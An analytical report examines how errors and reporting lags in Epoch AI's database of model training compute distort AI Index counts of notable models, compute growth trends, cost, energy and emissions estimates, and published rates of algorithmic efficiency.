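In June 2026, Epoch's database had 1,801 language models and 536 vision models from 2018 onward, and Epoch describes its coverage of these fields as the most thorough. Coverage of audio generation and other specialized fields is probably worse. Only 215 models in the database date from before 2010.

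Which models get counted also depends on where people look. For the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch's researchers thoroughly reviewed the releases of seven companies with enough hardware for large training runs, and searched leaderboards for high-scoring models from other developers. This is an efficient way to find large models that perform well, but it could miss a large model from a little-known developer that scored poorly, as a first attempt at a large training run might.

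Small models hardly affect the trend in the largest training runs, because they use far less compute. They do affect the number of models above a threshold, the average compute of all models, and each country's share. The full database is therefore a better starting point than the list of notable models for estimating how many models a 10²³ FLOP rule would cover.

### Did developers release fewer notable models?

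The AI Index appears to show that the number of notable models is falling. The 2026 edition lists 119 for 2023, 98 for 2024 and 95 for 2025, and concludes that developers released fewer notable models in 2025 than the year before. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported a much steeper fall, from 105 in 2023 to 61 in 2024. It suggested that the causes might include larger training runs, more complex technology and the difficulty of developing new approaches.

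Both editions use Epoch's database, the first as it stood on March 17, 2025, and the second as it stood on February 12, 2026. The table compares their totals for the same years.

| Year of release | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 51 | 37 | −27% |
| 2019 | 72 | 68 | −6% |
| 2020 | 54 | 50 | −7% |
| 2021 | 75 | 78 | +4% |
| 2022 | 86 | 91 | +6% |
| 2023 | 105 | 119 | +13% |
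| 2024 | 61 | 98 | +61% |
| 2025 | – | 95 | – |

In 11 months the total for 2024 rose by 37 models, and the drop from 2023 to 2024 shrank from 42 percent to 18 percent. Most of the drop that the 2025 edition tried to explain appeared because models were added to the database late (backfilling). Epoch had suspected this, noting in its 2025 thresholds study that a year-old snapshot of the database also showed a decline, but one that started in an earlier year. A decline that starts later in each new snapshot is a sign of reporting lag.

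The lag occurs because a very large model passes the cost test as soon as it comes out, while a small academic model may need years to collect enough citations. The 2025 edition counted no academic models for 2024 and included a warning that academic papers take longer to gain recognition.

The totals for 2018 to 2020 went down, which backfilling can't explain. A stricter citation test is a likely explanation, because it would remove older models that have between 1,000 and 5,000 citations and meet no other criterion for notability. But Stanford HAI doesn't give a reason for the drop, and Epoch doesn't say when it changed the test.

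The fairest comparison uses the first count for each year, because those counts were about equally incomplete. The first count rose 56 percent, from 61 models for 2024 to 95 for 2025. American models rose from 40 to 50, and Chinese models from 15 to 30. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition nevertheless reports a decline in every major region, because it compares the first count for 2025 with a 2024 count to which models had been added for another year.

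This doesn't prove that developers released more notable models in 2025. Epoch may have become quicker at finding new models, which would make its first count of 95 for 2025 more complete than its first count of 61 for 2024. But the fall from 98 to 95 is far too small to be meaningful. If each year's total grows by the next edition at the same rate as the previous year's total grew between the last two editions, the next edition will show about 126 models for 2023, 111 for 2024 and 153 for 2025.

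Backfilling also lowers the average compute of notable models, because the late additions are mostly small. Suppose the first count of a year has 60 models with 10²⁵ FLOP each, and 40 models with 10²³ FLOP each are added later. The average on a logarithmic scale drops from 10²⁵ to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A trend fitted to the first count would be too steep at its recent end. Missing estimates for large closed models have the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

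Forecasts depend on how much of the decline in notable models with a compute estimate is real. When Epoch made its threshold projections, the number of these models had fallen slightly since 2021. Its aggressive scenario attributed the fall entirely to reporting lag and assumed there would be 310 such models in 2030. The median scenario continued the growth since 2010 and reached 162, and the conservative one added three or four models a year and reached 68.

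Epoch also checked whether it should have based its projection on all notable models, including those without an estimate. In 2023 there were 70, not counting variants built on the same base model, and 44 of them had an estimate. Separate projections for 2030 gave 155 notable models in total and 140 with an estimate, so Epoch concluded that the choice made little difference. But those projections imply that the share of notable models with an estimate will rise from 63 percent to 90 percent. In Costa's sample, none of the closed models released in 2026 had one.

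## How does one wrong compute figure change the indicators built on it?

How much a wrong compute figure changes an indicator depends on which models share the error and on how the indicator is calculated. If every estimate in Epoch AI's database were twice the true value, the growth rate of training compute would still be correct. But the trend would appear to reach any threshold too early, and many cost estimates would double.

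### Errors that stay the same size

A growth rate compares figures from different dates, so an error that multiplies every figure by the same factor cancels out. Suppose the largest training run uses 10²⁵ FLOP in one year and 5 × 10²⁵ in the next. A method that doubles every estimate would give 2 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which is still fivefold growth.

The date at which the trend reaches a fixed level does change. If the estimates are too high, the trend seems to get there too early by:

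months = 12 × ln(size of the error) / ln(growth per year)

| Every estimate is too high by a factor of | Shift at fivefold growth a year | Shift at 2.5-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 | 17 months | 30 months |
| 31 | 26 months | 45 months |

The last three factors are the limits of Epoch's Confident, Likely and Speculative labels. A whole trend is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of 10, because errors that differ between models partly cancel. An error of a factor of 2 from a shared assumption, such as utilization, is much more plausible. Dates also become less certain when growth slows, because a slower trend takes longer to grow by the same factor.

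For example, Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, is a natural starting point for projecting the largest training run. At fivefold growth a year, that run would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in about May 2027. But at 30 percent utilization, Grok 4's estimated chip-hours give only a little over half the starting figure, which would move the date to about October 2027.

A moderate error in a model's compute figure may leave the model on the same side of a threshold, in which case indicators based on that threshold don't change. Epoch's figure for Grok 3 is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which makes it the first model above 10²⁶. If the true value is half that, Grok 3 still exceeds 10²⁶, and the date of the first model above that level stays the same. If the true value is a quarter of Epoch's figure, Grok 3 falls below the threshold and a different model becomes the first to cross it.

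### Errors that grow

An error that changes over time bends the trend. The compute that training figures leave out is one example, because the share they cover may be shrinking:

true growth = recorded growth × (first share / last share)^(1/years)

If the figures covered 95 percent of the relevant compute at first and 50 percent three years later, recorded growth of fivefold a year would mean true growth of about 6.2-fold a year. If the same drop took only one year, true growth that year would be 9.5-fold. Once the share of compute covered stops falling, the recorded growth rate is right again, although the figures stay at half the true level.

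Other slow changes have the opposite effect. The table uses invented inputs to compare three of them for a record that shows fivefold growth a year over three years.

| What changes over the three years | Growth after correcting for it |
|---|---|
| The counted share of compute falls from 95 to 50 percent | 6.2-fold |
| True utilization falls from 40 to 25 percent, but researchers keep assuming 40 percent | 4.3-fold |
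| Developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles the recorded operations per chip-hour | 4.0-fold |

If the first two changes happened together, true growth would be about 5.3-fold, so the recorded rate would be nearly right despite two large errors.

A fall in utilization is plausible because many developers now train mixture-of-experts models, which require chips to spend more time exchanging data. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the emissions from training thousands of open models, cites one study in which utilization dropped from 32.5 to 27.9 percent and another that found less than 10 percent in some cases. A researcher who still assumed 40 percent for such models would overestimate compute, but only for recent years.

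### One wrong point

An error in one model's compute figure affects a growth estimate most when the model is at the end of a trend that is short or includes few models. Suppose two models released five years apart give an estimated growth rate of fivefold a year. If the later model's figure could be wrong by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the true rate is between 4.0-fold and 6.2-fold a year, because 3^(1/5) is about 1.25. If the models were released only one year apart, the same fivefold estimate would have a range of 1.7-fold to 15-fold.

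Fitting a line through more models reduces the effect of an error in any one compute figure, as long as the models' errors are independent. The table applies a factor of 3 to different parts of an invented five-year record with fivefold growth.

| How someone calculates the trend | Wrong figures | Resulting growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From the first and last models only | The last one | 4.0 to 6.2 |
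| Line through six yearly models | The last one | 4.3 to 5.8 |
| Line through 60 evenly spaced models | The last one | 4.9 to 5.1 |
| Line through 60 evenly spaced models | The 12 newest, all in the same direction | 4.1 to 6.2 |

With 60 models, one bad estimate hardly matters, and an error in a model from the middle of the period doesn't change the slope. But if all 12 of the newest estimates share an error, the slope is about as uncertain as that of a line between two points. This could easily happen when several developers stop publishing details in the same year, because researchers may impute compute for all their new models from the same benchmark curves, and those curves may overestimate all of them.

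Mixing editions of a database can have a similar effect. For example, Epoch lowered its figure for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Someone who compared the old figure with Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ would find growth of 1.2-fold a year, while the newer figure gives 3.4-fold. The models came out only five months apart, so annualizing the growth magnifies the 1.5-fold revision.

Comparing the two models within one edition is also safer because Epoch AI based its Grok 4 estimate on Grok 3. An error in the Grok 3 figure would probably affect both estimates and leave their ratio unchanged.

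### Cost

To turn training compute into a cost, a researcher works out how many chip-hours the operations would take and multiplies by the price of an hour:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Denain and Wu use this formula for the two Chinese companies in their study. They assume Nvidia H800 chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, utilization of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The table applies their assumptions to an illustrative model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

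| Utilization | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 18.7 million | $28 million | $37 million | $56 million |
| 25 percent | 11.2 million | $17 million | $22 million | $34 million |
| 35 percent | 8.0 million | $12 million | $16 million | $24 million |

The highest cost in the table is 4.7 times the lowest, even though all the costs use the same FLOP figure. If that figure is wrong, every cost is wrong by the same factor.

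The number format also affects the cost estimate. For MiniMax-M2, the only model in their sample trained with 8-bit numbers, Denain and Wu use a peak speed of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which lowers the estimated cost by about a third compared with using the 16-bit speed. Researchers also sometimes disagree on basic specifications. Wang and colleagues list the H800 at 8.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization. At $2 an hour, those figures would put the cost of the same illustrative model at $17 million.

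### When utilization cancels

A wrong utilization assumption doesn't affect the cost estimate if the FLOP figure was calculated from chip-hours using the same assumption. Suppose a developer reports using 10 million H800-hours. A researcher who assumes 40 percent utilization would record about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing by the same peak speed and utilization gives back 10 million hours, which cost $20 million at $2 each. If the true utilization was 20 percent, the FLOP figure is twice the true value, but the cost is still right.

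The error doesn't cancel if the second calculation uses a different utilization. At 25 percent, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, the same FLOP would convert to 16 million hours and $32 million. The developer actually paid $20 million, so the estimate is 60 percent too high.

This is a real possibility because Denain and Wu take most of their FLOP figures from the AI Models database, for which Epoch AI normally assumes 30 to 50 percent utilization. They use a lower range because the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections to other chips. If Epoch counted a model's operations from its design and data, the FLOP figure doesn't depend on utilization and the lower range is appropriate. If Epoch started from chip-hours, the researcher should skip the FLOP figure and multiply the hours by the price per chip-hour.

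Epoch estimated Grok 4's cost from chip-hours, multiplying 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 an hour to get $490 million. Revising the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would not change this cost. A calculation that starts from the FLOP and assumes the usual utilization of 30 to 50 percent and a price of $2 an hour gives $560 million to $940 million. The second estimate is higher because the published FLOP and chip-hours imply a utilization above the usual range.

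### Energy and emissions

Emissions are one more step removed from the original estimate. Epoch AI calculated the figures for Grok 4 as follows:

1. Running H100s for 246 million hours at their maximum of 700 watts takes 172 GWh.
2. Multiplying by 2.03 to include other hardware, such as network switches, gives 350 GWh.
3. Multiplying by 1.2 to include cooling and power conversion gives 420 GWh.
4. Chips draw about three-quarters of their peak power on average during training, which brings the total to about 315 GWh. Epoch rounds this to 310.
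5. Generating electricity from natural gas, which powered xAI's data center in Memphis, emits about 0.49 kilograms of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The total is about 154,000 tons.

Epoch calculates its estimate of water use, about 750 million liters, from the same electricity figure. The estimates of cost, energy, water and emissions therefore all change in proportion to the chip-hours. The table shows how they would change if the chip-hours were wrong by a factor of 1.5.

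| Estimate for Grok 4 | 164 million hours | 246 million hours (Epoch) | 369 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $327 million | $490 million | $735 million |
| Electricity | 210 GWh | 315 GWh | 472 GWh |
| Water | 503 million liters | 754 million liters | 1,131 million liters |
| Emissions | 103,000 tons | 154,000 tons | 231,000 tons |

These four indicators share one source of error, so their consistency with one another is not evidence that any of them is correct.

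The AI Index's figure for the same training run is 72,816 tons, less than half of Epoch's. Stanford HAI's discussion of training emissions doesn't give the chip-hours or carbon intensity behind this number, but the calculation may have left out the power used by other equipment. At 700 watts per chip and 0.423 kilograms of emissions per kilowatt-hour, 246 million H100-hours alone would produce about 72,800 tons. The Index's figure for Grok 4 is also exactly 1.23 times its figure of 59,200 tons for Grok 3, which would fit 246 million hours for Grok 4 and 200 million for Grok 3.

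Stanford HAI therefore probably used Epoch's chip-hours but left out the overheads. Epoch's factors for other hardware, cooling and average power multiply to 1.83, and its carbon intensity is 1.16 times Stanford HAI's, which together account for the whole 2.1-fold gap. Epoch's total is the better estimate of what the data center emitted, since the switches and cooling use electricity too.

If both estimates rest on the same hours, the range from 73,000 to 154,000 tons doesn't reflect uncertainty in the hours, which are the hardest input to know. If xAI used a third fewer hours than Epoch estimates, both figures would fall by a third and would still differ by a factor of 2.1.

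Other published numbers add even less information. The Ukrainian news site Mezha reported about 140,000 tons for Grok 4, along with the same 310 million kilowatt-hours and 750 million liters. It was probably repeating an earlier version of Epoch's estimate that used a lower carbon intensity.

Epoch AI uses different overheads across its work. For 2025, the power field in its AI Models database uses 1.82 for server hardware and 1.08 for cooling and other facility losses, compared with the 2.03 and 1.2 it used for Grok 4. With the database's values and the same allowance for average power, the estimates of Grok 4's energy use and emissions would fall by about a fifth, to 254 GWh and 124,000 tons. Epoch AI's data on GPU clusters uses a third value for facility losses, 1.14, which is an average for AI data centers in 2023.

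What an estimate includes can matter much more than any of these factors. According to *Amortizing AI training carbon footprint*, the final run produced 37 percent of total project emissions for the language model BLOOM, 50 percent for OLMo and 4 percent for the speech model Moshi. Estimates of the final runs alone would have to be multiplied by 2.7, 2 and 25, respectively, to cover the whole projects.

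### Does utilization cancel for energy?

The effect on energy depends on how much power a chip uses while it waits for data. In Wang and colleagues' main formula, power falls in proportion to utilization. A chip running at half the speed takes twice as long but draws half the power, so utilization cancels out and energy depends only on FLOP. In their formula for models with known FLOP but unknown training time, power is fixed, so lower utilization means a longer run and more energy.

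With their values for the H800 (550 watts, 8.0 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 40 percent utilization), a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would need 1.9 GWh by the first formula and 4.8 GWh by the second, before overheads. Epoch observes that chips draw about three-quarters of peak power during training, even though typical utilization is only 30 to 50 percent, which supports the second formula. A researcher who calculates energy from counted operations therefore needs a good value for utilization.

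An error in FLOP also doesn't always carry over in full to an emissions estimate. When Wang and colleagues know a model's FLOP but not its hardware, they use a regression in which emissions rise with FLOP to the power of 0.83. Doubling the FLOP multiplies the emissions estimate by 1.8, and a tenfold error in FLOP becomes a 6.8-fold error in emissions. When they know only the number of parameters, the exponent is 1.45, so doubling the parameters multiplies the estimate by 2.7.

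### How much of the uncertainty comes from FLOP?

Wang and colleagues estimate that training 5,227 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models, emitted about 60,000 tons of CO₂ equivalent, give or take 24,000. That is less than the AI Index's figure for Grok 4 alone. They attribute 66 percent of the uncertainty to FLOP, 27 percent to hardware and running conditions, and 7 percent to the carbon intensity of the grid. A regulator could conclude from this that developers should disclose FLOP first.

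But the percentages follow mostly from the uncertainties Wang and colleagues assumed. They varied FLOP by 30 percent, hardware and running conditions by 20 percent, and carbon intensity by 10 percent, and measured how much each changed the estimate. When a result is a product of quantities with small independent errors, its squared percentage error is approximately the sum of their squared percentage errors. The squares are 900, 400 and 100, which are 64, 29 and 7 percent of the total. The published shares differ from these by a small enough amount that random sampling could explain it.

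The data on the models barely affect the shares, because the same three percentages give the same shares for a tiny model as for a very large one. Different assumptions would change the shares, even if they came from the same paper. Wang and colleagues list a range of typical errors for each input, and the last two rows of the table use the midpoints of those ranges.

| Assumed errors | Share from FLOP | Share from hardware and running conditions | Share from carbon intensity |
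|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 20 and 10 percent, as published | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 20, 30 and 10 percent | 29% | 64% | 7% |
| Their typical errors, for models with known FLOP | 11% | 64% | 25% |
| Their typical errors, for models with unknown FLOP | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Models with known FLOP account for 93 percent of the estimated emissions, so hardware and running conditions may matter more than FLOP for most of the total.

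One of their experiments also suggests this. They took models with detailed disclosures, hid some of the details, and estimated the emissions again. When they hid the hardware type and training time but kept the FLOP, the median error was 57 percent, far more than a 20 percent uncertainty in hardware would produce. When they hid the FLOP as well, the median error rose to 99 percent, so FLOP does matter a lot for models that disclose almost nothing.

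For the models with known FLOP, nine out of ten estimates were off by at most 120 percent. An estimate 120 percent too high is 2.2 times the true value, although Wang and colleagues describe the estimates as differing by no more than about 1.2 times.

### Shared and separate errors in simulations

Denain and Wu estimate their uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation with randomly chosen inputs. In each of 50,000 rounds, they draw one utilization and one price and apply them to every model. They reason that both depend mainly on the market and the period, so if one model was expensive to train per operation, the others probably were too.

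If they had drawn separate values for each model, high and low draws would have canceled and the total would have looked much more certain. The table applies their pre-training ranges to a made-up company whose models all cost the same.

| Number of models | 90 percent range of total cost, shared draws | 90 percent range of total cost, separate draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Within a factor of 2.0 | Within a factor of 2.0 |
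| 10 | Within a factor of 2.0 | Within a factor of 1.3 |
| 100 | Within a factor of 2.0 | Within a factor of 1.1 |

In reality, utilization is probably partly shared and partly specific to each model, because a company may use the same chips for a video model and a language model but run them at different speeds. If errors are measured on a logarithmic scale, the variance of their average is:

shared variance + separate variance / number of models

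Suppose the shared error is within a factor of 1.6 and the separate error within a factor of 2.3, both with 90 percent confidence. The combined error is then within a factor of 2.6 for one model and about 1.7 for the average of ten. Adding more models never brings it below 1.6.

Wang and colleagues faced the same choice for their total. They divided the models into three groups by how much the developers had disclosed, and assigned the groups errors of 10, 55 and 120 percent. The average, weighted by each group's share of emissions, is about 45 percent, which they report as roughly 40. Averaging this way treats every error as shared. If the roughly 2,600 entries in the middle group had equal emissions and independent errors of 55 percent, the error in that group's total would be about 1 percent.

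It is more accurate to treat the errors as shared here, because the estimates for many of the models depend on the same defaults. Wang and colleagues assume an A100-class chip when they can't identify a GPU, a factor of 1.2 for cooling and other losses at every data center, and a correction factor of 1.5 for every mixture-of-experts model. They consider 1.4 to 2.0 realistic for that correction. If 2.0 is right, the estimates for all the mixture-of-experts models that rely on it are a quarter too low.

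With shared draws, two models always get the same utilization and price, so these inputs cancel and add no uncertainty to the ratio of the models' costs. With separate draws, the ratio could be off by a factor of 2.7. Denain and Wu's method therefore suits their estimates of each company's total, but it may make differences between models look too certain.

Their simulation also varies FLOP only for models without a usable figure in Epoch's database, so the ranges they publish don't account for any errors in the recorded figures.

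Sevilla and colleagues, by contrast, gave each model its own random error when they tested their 2022 trend. That test couldn't show the effect of an error shared only by the newest models, which would have changed the trend's slope. An error shared by every model would have left the slope the same.

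## Do estimates of algorithmic efficiency inherit the same errors?

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency inherit most errors in estimates of training compute, because researchers usually calculate efficiency as a remainder. They measure how much performance has grown, subtract the part that extra compute explains, and attribute the rest to better methods. If a database records too little growth in compute, they will overestimate algorithmic progress.

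### Efficiency as a remainder

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output that labor and capital don't explain. The usual model is:

capability = algorithmic efficiency × training compute

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so:

log growth in efficiency = log growth in capability − log growth in compute

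Researchers express capability as effective compute, the compute that an older, fixed method would need for the same results. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year and recorded training compute grows fivefold, dividing the first by the second gives threefold annual growth in efficiency.

The table takes the three invented errors used earlier for compute growth and shows their effect on efficiency when the total stays 15-fold.

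| What the record misses over three years | True growth in compute | True growth in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0-fold | 3.0-fold |
| The counted share of compute falls from 95 to 50 percent | 6.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Utilization falls from 40 to 25 percent | 4.3-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | 4.0-fold | 3.8-fold |

Compute growth and efficiency growth multiply to 15 in every row, so a forecaster who takes both from the same data gets the right total. A forecaster who corrects compute growth to 6.2-fold but keeps the old threefold efficiency growth gets 18.6-fold, which counts the missing compute twice, once as compute and once as efficiency. An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor doesn't change either growth rate.

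The split matters most if compute stops growing. Over five years, efficiency gains alone would raise effective compute 243-fold if efficiency grew threefold a year, but only 80-fold if it grew 2.4-fold a year.

Training figures can reasonably leave out experiments when the question is how much compute a method needs, because experiments are part of finding better methods. But reinforcement learning, synthetic data and teacher models contribute directly to the finished model, so leaving them out makes it look more efficient than it is.

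### A distilled model

DistilBERT nearly matched the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3 percent of BERT's training compute. If the small loss in capability is ignored, effective compute stayed the same while recorded compute fell 33-fold, so efficiency rose 33-fold. If BERT's training is also counted, DistilBERT needed 103 percent of BERT's compute, and the gain disappears.

Both answers are extreme, because a teacher can have many students. If ten students shared BERT's compute equally, each would need 13 percent of it, including the student's own training, and the gain would be about 7.7-fold. Epoch AI also notes that running the teacher to produce training material takes compute, which would lower the gain further.

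This affects published estimates. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) looked for the smallest models that score at least 15 percent, after correcting for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Among major developers, the compute required fell 50-fold, from 10²³·¹ FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10²¹·⁴ for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

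Nvidia made Minitron 4B by removing parts of a larger model, Nemotron-4 15B, and then distilling the original model into what was left. 10²¹·⁴ FLOP is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia reported training the larger model on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP by the short formula. Counting that compute would turn the 50-fold saving into a nearly sixfold increase.

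Nvidia presumably had other uses for Nemotron-4 15B, so counting all of its compute toward Minitron overstates the compute Minitron required. But a developer without such a model to start from couldn't match the 50-fold saving.

### Estimates from parameters and data

The most cited estimate comes mainly from Epoch's researchers. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used over 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well language models predicted two standard text collections, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. It found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), which is about a threefold reduction a year (1.8-fold to 5.3-fold).

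They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training data, D:

error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

They then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow exponentially with the publication year. If the fitted growth rate for N is 0.5 a year, a model published two years later performs as if it had 2.7 times as many parameters. Adding the growth rates for parameters and data gives the growth rate for effective compute.

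This method doesn't use the training compute column in Epoch's database, so compute figures imputed from scores can't affect its estimate. Wrong parameter counts or dataset sizes still would. The estimate covers only pre-training, so leaving out reinforcement learning doesn't distort it.

Its main weakness is the statistical assumption that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. According to Anson Ho's Epoch AI essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result substantially in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." A recalculation with updated data also widened the interval, to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year.

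Mertens and colleagues found that, relative to small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much performance out of its compute and Microsoft 60.5 times as much. Some of Microsoft's lead probably also comes from uncounted compute, since stronger models generated much of the training data for its Phi models.

### Estimates from Epoch's compute figures

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper from Epoch and Google DeepMind, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, C. They related it to training compute, F:

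C = k × ln F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute if the method stays the same, and b measures how good the method is. The estimate of k comes from Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1 families, because the models within each family share a training recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

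Solving the equation for efficiency shows how a compute error affects it:

efficiency = e^(b/k) = e^(C/k) / F

Halving the compute estimate for a model doubles its implied efficiency. When Epoch raised its estimate of GPT-4.5's compute roughly sixfold, the model's implied efficiency therefore fell to about a sixth of its previous value.

The slope is an even larger source of uncertainty. It comes from 12 models. Using the LLaMA 2 slope alone gives a fourfold yearly reduction, while using the LLaMA 3.1 slope alone gives a 20-fold reduction. Across the three families, the 95 percent intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. Meta published these models' parameter and token counts, so errors in Epoch's estimates probably contribute little to this part of the uncertainty.

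Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main analysis. They don't describe excluding imputed compute values, which Epoch AI recommends for any study of benchmarks and compute. Including those values would bias the estimated efficiency gains downward. An imputed value is too high when a developer's methods are unusually efficient, so subtracting it would hide the developer's advantage. Leaving out the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher has the opposite effect, so the two errors could partly cancel.

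### How wrong entries produced a 200-fold estimate

The highest well-known estimate depends most directly on Epoch's database. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Progress at the frontier is instead the increase, due to better methods, in the highest capability that a given amount of compute can reach.

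Scher combined Epoch's compute figures with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each capability level, he took the first model to reach it and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through their compute figures. The median reduction across levels was 16-fold a year, and the average, using weights he chose subjectively, was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. Overall, he expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

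Because this method selects the models trained with the least compute, a compute figure that is far too low can determine the trend, while one that is too high is usually excluded. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher reports that early versions gave rates of around 200-fold a year because Epoch's database had wrong compute figures for a few models, including Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He checked the influential entries by hand and corrected them.

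Random errors in compute estimates have a similar effect. Suppose ten models reach the same score in one year, and all of them truly used 10²⁴ FLOP. If their estimates have independent errors within Epoch's Confident range, the lowest estimate will typically be about 2.8 times too low, or about 8.6 times too low with errors in the Likely range. A method that relies on the lowest estimate would show progress although nothing had improved.

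Scher used only compute figures labeled Confident or Likely. This removes most imputed figures, because Epoch normally labels those Speculative. He also repeated the analysis with other filters.

| Compute figures included | Median reduction per year | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 13-fold | 47-fold |
| Confident and Likely | 16-fold | 57-fold |
| All | 70-fold | 55-fold |

The weighted average barely changes because Scher gave no weight to the four highest capability levels, which Speculative figures distort most. One of these levels shows a reduction of more than 10¹⁶-fold a year.

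Missing compute estimates also distort the results. The compute needed to reach an index score of 45 appears to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because the trend starts with Grok 3, which has a very large recorded training run. Scher notes that OpenAI's o1 reached that score earlier and plausibly used less compute, but it isn't in the data because it has no compute estimate. Dropping Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B from the whole analysis lowers the weighted average to 44-fold and leaves the median at 16-fold.

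Scher made a forecast that could test his rate. Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and he predicted that by September 29, 2026, some model would match its score with about 1.9 × 10²³. A critic who considered the method unreliable predicted 3 × 10²³, which also implies a fast decline. Checking either forecast requires a compute estimate for the later model, probably from Epoch's database again.

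### Retraining models

Researchers can avoid the database by training old and new designs themselves and measuring the compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) describes such experiments, which compare modern transformers with LSTMs, the type of network most language models used before 2017.

The gain depends heavily on scale. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the curves to 10²³ FLOP gives a total gain of over 20,000-fold, or about 2.2-fold a year. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested improvements together gave a 7.9-fold gain, or about 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

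Gundlach's team used Epoch's data only to decide which scale counts as the frontier, based on the trend in training compute among Epoch's notable models. An error in that trend matters much less here than in the other methods. If the two measured gains are extended as a power law, a frontier ten times as high would raise the total gain about 2.6-fold and the yearly rate from 2.2-fold to about 2.4-fold.

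The extrapolation is a bigger problem, because the largest training runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the scale of the headline result. The LSTM runs were smaller still. The estimate of the efficiency gain from better training data came from earlier literature, not from the experiments. Critics also objected that Gundlach's team tested only a few refinements to the transformer and left out many that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI now use. The team answered that it was only trying to explain progress up to 2023.

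Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a second retraining study, which used a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters instead of the full 1.5 billion. It separates methods that help at every size, such as layer normalization, from methods that help mainly in large models, such as multi-query attention, which saves memory. A small experiment can therefore underestimate the improvements that matter most to the largest developers.

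Most work from 2026 again relies on released models or earlier estimates. For example, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four existing measurements, including the 8-month halving time for language models and a 9-month halving time for image recognition (95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months).

### What the remainder contains

Even if compute figures were perfect, the progress not explained by compute would reflect more than new algorithms. Researchers disagree about how much of it comes from distillation, better data, or old methods that work better at larger scale.

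Ho, Denain and colleagues exclude distilled models because they want to know what a final training run achieves. Scher includes them because anyone catching up can learn from existing models, so he counts the compute that distillation saves. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, and the choice made little difference in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimated gains of about fivefold a year with distilled models and sixfold without them. But developers often don't disclose distillation, so the sample without distilled models may still contain some.

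Ho credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the argument that better data helps explain efficiency gains, because developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and often synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about, and pay billions of dollars for it. Ho finds this persuasive because a tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs are fairly similar. But he isn't sure that data explains everything, since studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also find fast progress.

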